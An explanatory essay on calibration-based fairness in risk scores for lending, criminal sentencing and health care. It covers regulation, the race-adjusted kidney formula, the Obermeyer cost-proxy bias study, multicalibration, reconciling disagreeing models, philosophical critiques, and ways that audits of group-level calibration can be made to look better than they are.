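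Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms sued in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21, and written arguments continue until January 12, 2027. For now, a lender whose race-blind score is badly miscalibrated for one group has probably not broken Regulation B if the error was unintentional. Home lenders may still be liable, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on discriminatory effects.

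Inferring the group from other data is risky too. The revised commentary still covers neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic, if the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic. A lender who added the district to its model because it reveals race would invite that accusation, even if the only aim was better calibration. A lender who had always used the district would be much safer, even if its model were identical. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* also describes a new ban on using race or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

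In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that the COMPAS risk score used at his sentencing took account of his sex. The state replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a score that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that using sex served accuracy and found no violation of due process. This is the clearest judicial support for group-specific calibration, but it is narrow. The defendant did not bring an equal protection claim, the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts, and the court did not endorse the use of race. The court also required that judges receive written warnings with the scores, including one that such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change.

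The US health department's 2024 rule on discrimination in health care covers tools that support decisions about patients, from simple formulas to AI. Hospitals and other providers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule does not ban those inputs outright. Because the duty applies to tools with these inputs, a race-blind score that is badly miscalibrated for Black patients is easier to overlook than a score that uses race and is well calibrated for them.

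EU data protection law treats ethnicity, health and religion as sensitive data that organisations generally may not process. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A correction that needs each new applicant's ethnicity would still need that data after the permission ended. Sex and age are not sensitive data under this law, so the exception matters mainly for ethnicity and health. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so a developer should check which text applies.

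### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors have debated this most concretely over estimates of kidney function. They use the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the standard formula, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured function. The 2009 version therefore multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised an estimate of 20, the level at which American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant, to 23.

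Critics objected that race is a crude social category, and that the multiplier made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care. Defenders answered that dropping it would make the estimates less accurate for Black patients. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula refitted without race. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its developers compared the options with directly measured kidney function. The table gives the median error in the usual units, with a plus sign where the formula overstated function.

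| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, multiplier simply deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Like the blind score of 0.375 in the lending example, the refitted formula splits the error almost evenly between the groups. The gap between them is about 7.5 units, against 3.2 with the multiplier, so the old formula was better on calibration alone. But the old formula's larger error fell on Black patients and made them look healthier than they were, while the new one errs towards earlier referral for them. That is a reasonable trade-off for decisions about a transplant list, and from 2023 the American transplant network had hospitals credit Black patients with waiting time they had lost because of the multiplier. It is less clearly good when a low estimate leads a doctor to withhold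 a drug or turn down a potential kidney donor.

A second blood marker, cystatin C, varies much less with race. The 2021 race-free formula that combined it with creatinine was more accurate than the race-free formula based on creatinine alone and left a smaller difference between the groups. The cystatin C test costs more and not every laboratory offers it, but using it reduces the error without recording a patient's race.

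## What unfairness can remain in a score that is calibrated for every subgroup?

The refitted kidney formula could be checked against directly measured kidney function. Lenders, courts and hospitals usually have only a recorded outcome, which multicalibration treats as the truth. If the record is wrong for one group, a score can match it in every subgroup and still misjudge the people in that group.

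### When the recorded outcome is wrong

American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used score was biased even though it was calibrated. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The score did not use race. It was meant to identify patients with complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

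| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost but not for health. The hospital automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile to the programme, and at that cut-off Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to spending, which was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. If the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with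 sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill, the Black share of those chosen would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Multicalibration on costs would have left most of the gap in illness. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost about 4% more than white patients, so a correction would have raised their scores only slightly.

Correcting a fair score can make it biased if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups fall ill, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. A score of 0.30 for everyone matches the true rate of illness in both groups. An auditor who uses the diagnoses finds rates of 27% and 18%, so the max ECE is 0.12, and a correction algorithm lowers the scores to 0.27 and 0.18. The auditor now finds no error, but a clinic that treats people with scores above 0.25 stops treating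 the group whose cases doctors miss more often.

This objection applies equally to other criteria, such as error rates and accuracy, because they are calculated from the same records. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by checking group calibration against illness instead of cost. They then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

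| Outcome the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients and changed the other columns much less. The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it switched to an outcome that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The switch required no new statistical method and achieved a much larger improvement than most correction algorithms do.

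*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls biased outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle in criminal justice, since courts see only arrests and convictions, and police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offences. The paper suggests predicting violent crime instead, because the racial mix of people arrested for it roughly matches what victims report. Biased inputs are easier to deal with. If drug arrests exaggerate Black defendants' past drug dealing but the outcome is accurate, Black defendants with such arrests will reoffend less often than their scores imply, and multicalibration will lower those scores.

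### Scores that leave out useful information

A calibrated score can also be unfair to a group by ignoring information that distinguishes its members. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a hypothetical bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, who mostly live in postcodes with many defaults. If Black and white borrowers default equally often within each postcode, scores based on postcode alone are calibrated for both races. The bank can then use them to turn away Black applicants whose income and credit history would have qualified them. American banks once did something similar, called redlining.

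A calibrated score can also favour a group by being less precise for it. Suppose half of white defendants have a risk of 0.10 and half a risk of 0.40, and a judge detains anyone who scores 0.30 or above. A score that ignores the difference gives every white defendant 0.25, so the judge releases them all while detaining Black defendants whose risk is 0.40. Reporting only "low", "medium" and "high" can have the same effect. If the high category starts at 0.30 for one group and at 0.45 for another, people in that category may still reoffend at a rate of 50% in both groups, because the first group has more people with very high risks. The categories are then calibrated, but a person with a risk of 0.40 is "high" in one group and "medium" in the other.

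*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) argues that comparing scores with outcomes cannot, on its own, show whether somebody designed a score this way. The paper reports no known evidence that any organisation had done it on purpose. But a developer who leaves out a good predictor through inexperience gets the same result, and that seems to be the more common danger.

Multicalibration addresses this problem if the collection includes the right groups. Suppose previous convictions separate white defendants with a risk of 0.10 from those with a risk of 0.40, and both groups receive a pooled score of 0.25. If the collection includes people with and without convictions, an audit will find that the score is off by 0.15 for each group. If nobody recorded convictions, no calibration audit can find the problem. When the data include convictions, an auditor can also detect the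 problem by training a better model and comparing its accuracy with that of the pooled score, since pooling raises the Brier score for white defendants from 0.165 to 0.1875.

### Two good scores, one applicant

Even when a score uses its data well, other scores may do so too. In the next example, 1,000 applicants fall into four groups of 250. One lender's score uses only the length of an applicant's credit history, and another's uses only whether the applicant rents or owns their home.

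| Applicants | Actual risk | First score | Second score | Both scores after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, rent | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Short history, own | 30% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Long history, rent | 30% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Long history, own | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both original scores are calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.20 each. If men and women are spread evenly over the rows, both scores are also calibrated for each sex. But with a cut-off of 0.29, the lenders make opposite decisions about 500 people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the legal and technical scholars who named this a "crisis of justifiability". A refused applicant can fairly ask why the lender used one score when an equally accurate one would have approved the loan.

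Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, showed that two parties who accept the same data need not keep disagreeing. Among people for whom the first score is clearly higher than the second, the two scores imply different average outcomes, so at least one must be wrong, and the data show which. Shifting that score so that its average matches the group's true average lowers its squared error, as an HKRR shift does. Repeating this for each area of disagreement must end with two scores that almost agree almost everywhere.

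In the example, the 250 owners with a short history default at 30%, so both scores are off by 0.10 and move to 0.30. The same happens to the renters with a long history. Each Brier score falls to 0.195.

Two lenders' scores can agree and still be wrong, as Roth and colleagues stress. Both lenders now give a score of 0.40 to people whose risk is 50% and 0.20 to people whose risk is 10%. The shared score is no longer calibrated, although one more round of ordinary recalibration would fix that here.

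In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the reconciliation procedure 4,517 times on five common fairness datasets, using pairs of models with similar accuracy whose scores differed by more than 0.20 for at least 5% of people. Every run ended within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands, and in nearly all cases the disagreement fell to zero. With more than two models, the result depended on the order in which they were reconciled. On one income dataset, the final squared error was 0.146 in one order and 0.155 in another, so an applicant's score can still depend on an arbitrary choice.

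Behzad and colleagues also prove that if one of the two models is accurate for a minority group, the other will become nearly as accurate for it. But the guarantee covers only groups whose share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α), where ε is the permitted disagreement between the models and α is the share of people for whom they may disagree by more than that. With the values used in the experiments, ε = 0.20 and α = 0.05, a group would have to make up at least 97% of the population. Protecting a group of 10% would require about ε = 0.001 and α = 0.002, and therefore far more data.

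The models still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who gains nothing from hearing that the models agree about 99% of other people. They reply that so few cases remain that an organisation can send them to human experts or give them the more favourable score. This is a good reply if the remaining 1% are scattered across the population. But if they all come from a group that makes up 2% of the population, half of that group has no settled score.

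### What the score is used for

A judge can use a calibrated score to see how often people with that score reoffend, but not to decide whom to detain. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* derives a rule for detaining someone when their risk exceeds the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing the crime. The cut-off is 50% if preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs and 25% if it is worth four times as much, but neither ratio comes from the data. The paper adds that society might want a higher cut-off for a single parent than for someone without children, because detaining the parent does more harm.

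The omniprediction theorem partly addresses this problem, since one multicalibrated score can serve judges who weigh false positives against false negatives in different ratios. Casacuberta and colleagues note that the newest constructions of such scores still rely on multicalibration or a close relative. But someone still has to choose the ratio, and a bad ratio produces bad decisions even when the score is perfect.

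Decisions based on a score also change outcomes. Suppose half of the patients with a score of 0.50 would be admitted as emergencies without help, and a clinic sends nurses to everyone above 0.40. With the visits, only 30% of these patients are admitted. An auditor who compares scores with outcomes concludes that the score is 20 percentage points too high. If the clinic lowers the score to 0.30, these patients lose their visits the next year, and half of them are admitted.

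The relevant outcome is what would have happened without the visits, which nobody observes for the patients who got them. Nor does anybody observe whether detained defendants would have reoffended if released. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the care programme on the health measures they used, and any audit of a score already in use needs similar checks. Judges and doctors vary a great deal in how they treat similar people, so researchers can compare the outcomes as one source of evidence.

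The problem is worse in predictive policing. When officers patrol more where a model predicts crime, they record more crime there. The new records match the predictions, so the score can look well calibrated in every neighbourhood.

### Is calibration within groups necessary for fairness?

Philosophers have argued about whether any of these statistical tests is part of fairness itself. The usual reference point is Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), which lists eleven criteria, three for scores and eight for yes-or-no predictions, and asks whether a plainly fair prediction method could violate them. Hedden uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals because of their group.

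His test case uses coins. Each person has a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and the groups are two rooms of people. The method uses only the label. In the following numbers, the label is the score, and the method predicts heads if the label is above 0.50.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 15 at 0.60, 5 at 0.20 | 10 at 0.70, 10 at 0.30 |
| Expected share of heads | 50% | 50% |
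| Share predicted to get heads | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 70% |
| Average score among people who get heads | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The rooms differ on all ten criteria other than calibration, even though their base rates are equal. Yet nobody could predict better, and no prediction uses the room. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be some evidence of unfairness. The predictions are calibrated in each room, but this doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration, and Hedden says only that it may.

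A reply, published in summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts the logic but denies that it applies to most automated systems in use. A coin's label describes the coin completely and accurately, but a lender's model has to estimate risk from records that may describe one group much better than another. Unequal error rates may then be a sign of a problem, and the reply suggests that some of the criteria may be necessary for some widely used systems.

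Those who defend equal error rates usually argue that people who behave alike should be treated alike. Elzayn and Goldin call this horizontal equity: two people who both repay their loans should get similar scores whatever their group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues against equalising error rates, using the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute. With a single 25% cut-off for violent crime, false positive rates differ by race. Equalising them with the smallest overall loss takes cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants, so judges would detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants at higher risk. Pooling the scores of Black defendants until the rates match is another way, but it lowers the AUC from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This is a strong argument against making equal error rates a target, but a difference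 in error rates can still be a useful warning sign.

Some philosophers reject calibration as a requirement of fairness but keep equal error rates. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), Loi and Heitz consider a judge whose parole decisions rely on scores that are miscalibrated between men and women but lead to equal false positive and false negative rates. They argue that this is not discrimination, because prisoners are harmed by being misclassified, and men and women are misclassified at the same rates. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't call an employer unfairly biased merely because its judgements are not calibrated between groups, so it is hard to see why an algorithm should face a stricter rule.

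Loi and Heitz have a good case when a judge sees only a flag and not the numerical score. Their case doesn't extend to a lender that sets interest by the score, which would overcharge one group if a score of 0.30 overstated that group's risk, or to a doctor who tells a patient the risk.

Lily Hu argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that the reference class problem undermines every attempt to infer fairness for individuals from group statistics, including error rates. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and the statistics don't determine which rate is an individual's true probability. Hu also warns against theorising from stylised cases. The coin example is such a case, because each coin has one label and no one has to choose its reference class.

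Multicalibration reduces the problem by covering many reference classes at once but does not eliminate it, as the example of the two lenders shows. Hu is right that calibration cannot determine what one applicant's score of 0.30 means, but a lender still makes better decisions about a group when the group's scores are right on average.

Others want to replace the statistics with causal models. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that different causal explanations can produce identical data, so a statistical test cannot tell them apart. In the hospital data, costs were low for Black patients because they had poor access to care, but a calibration table does not show that reason. However, a causal model needs expert knowledge and assumptions that the data often can't test.

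Some complaints also cannot be expressed as comparisons between groups. A defendant jailed for what a model predicts he may do has such a complaint, even if the model treats every group alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* includes both comparative and non-comparative complaints, but leaves open whether the non-comparative ones concern fairness or justice more broadly.

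### Choosing the groups, the bins and the test data

An organisation that audits its own score can often lower the reported maximum subgroup calibration error without changing anyone's score. Suppose group B has 500 members. Half score 0.12 and default at 20%, and half score 0.28 and default at 12%. Group B is part of a broader category, "minority applicants". The other 4,500 people in that category are split equally between the same two scores, and they default at the rates their scores predict.

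| What the organisation reports | Largest ECE |
|---|---|
| Group B on the list, ten bins | 0.12 |
| Group B on the list, two bins | 0.04 |
| Only the broader category on the list, ten bins | 0.012 |
| Only the broader category on the list, two bins | 0.004 |

The reported error falls by a factor of 30, and each step can be justified on statistical grounds, because wider bins reduce noise and a larger group gives a more reliable estimate. A minimum group size of 501 would exclude group B.

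The choice and use of test data can also make a score look better calibrated than it is. A lender that tests only on the loans it approved never learns how its score performs for the people it refused. A developer can try several corrections on the test set and publish the best, or test on the same records used to fit the correction, where nearly any flexible method looks calibrated. A score with few distinct values can also look better calibrated, since it shows less chance error in small groups.

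Fixing the groups, bins and minimum size before anyone sees the results would stop most of this, especially if a regulator or an affected community chooses the groups. Adding Brier scores to a published table of all the groups makes merging and pooling easier to spot. Letting outsiders test the scores against anonymised records goes further, because they can search for groups the organisation left off its list, as the test by Feng and colleagues does. They can also ask for data on a second outcome, which is how researchers found the health-care score's bias.
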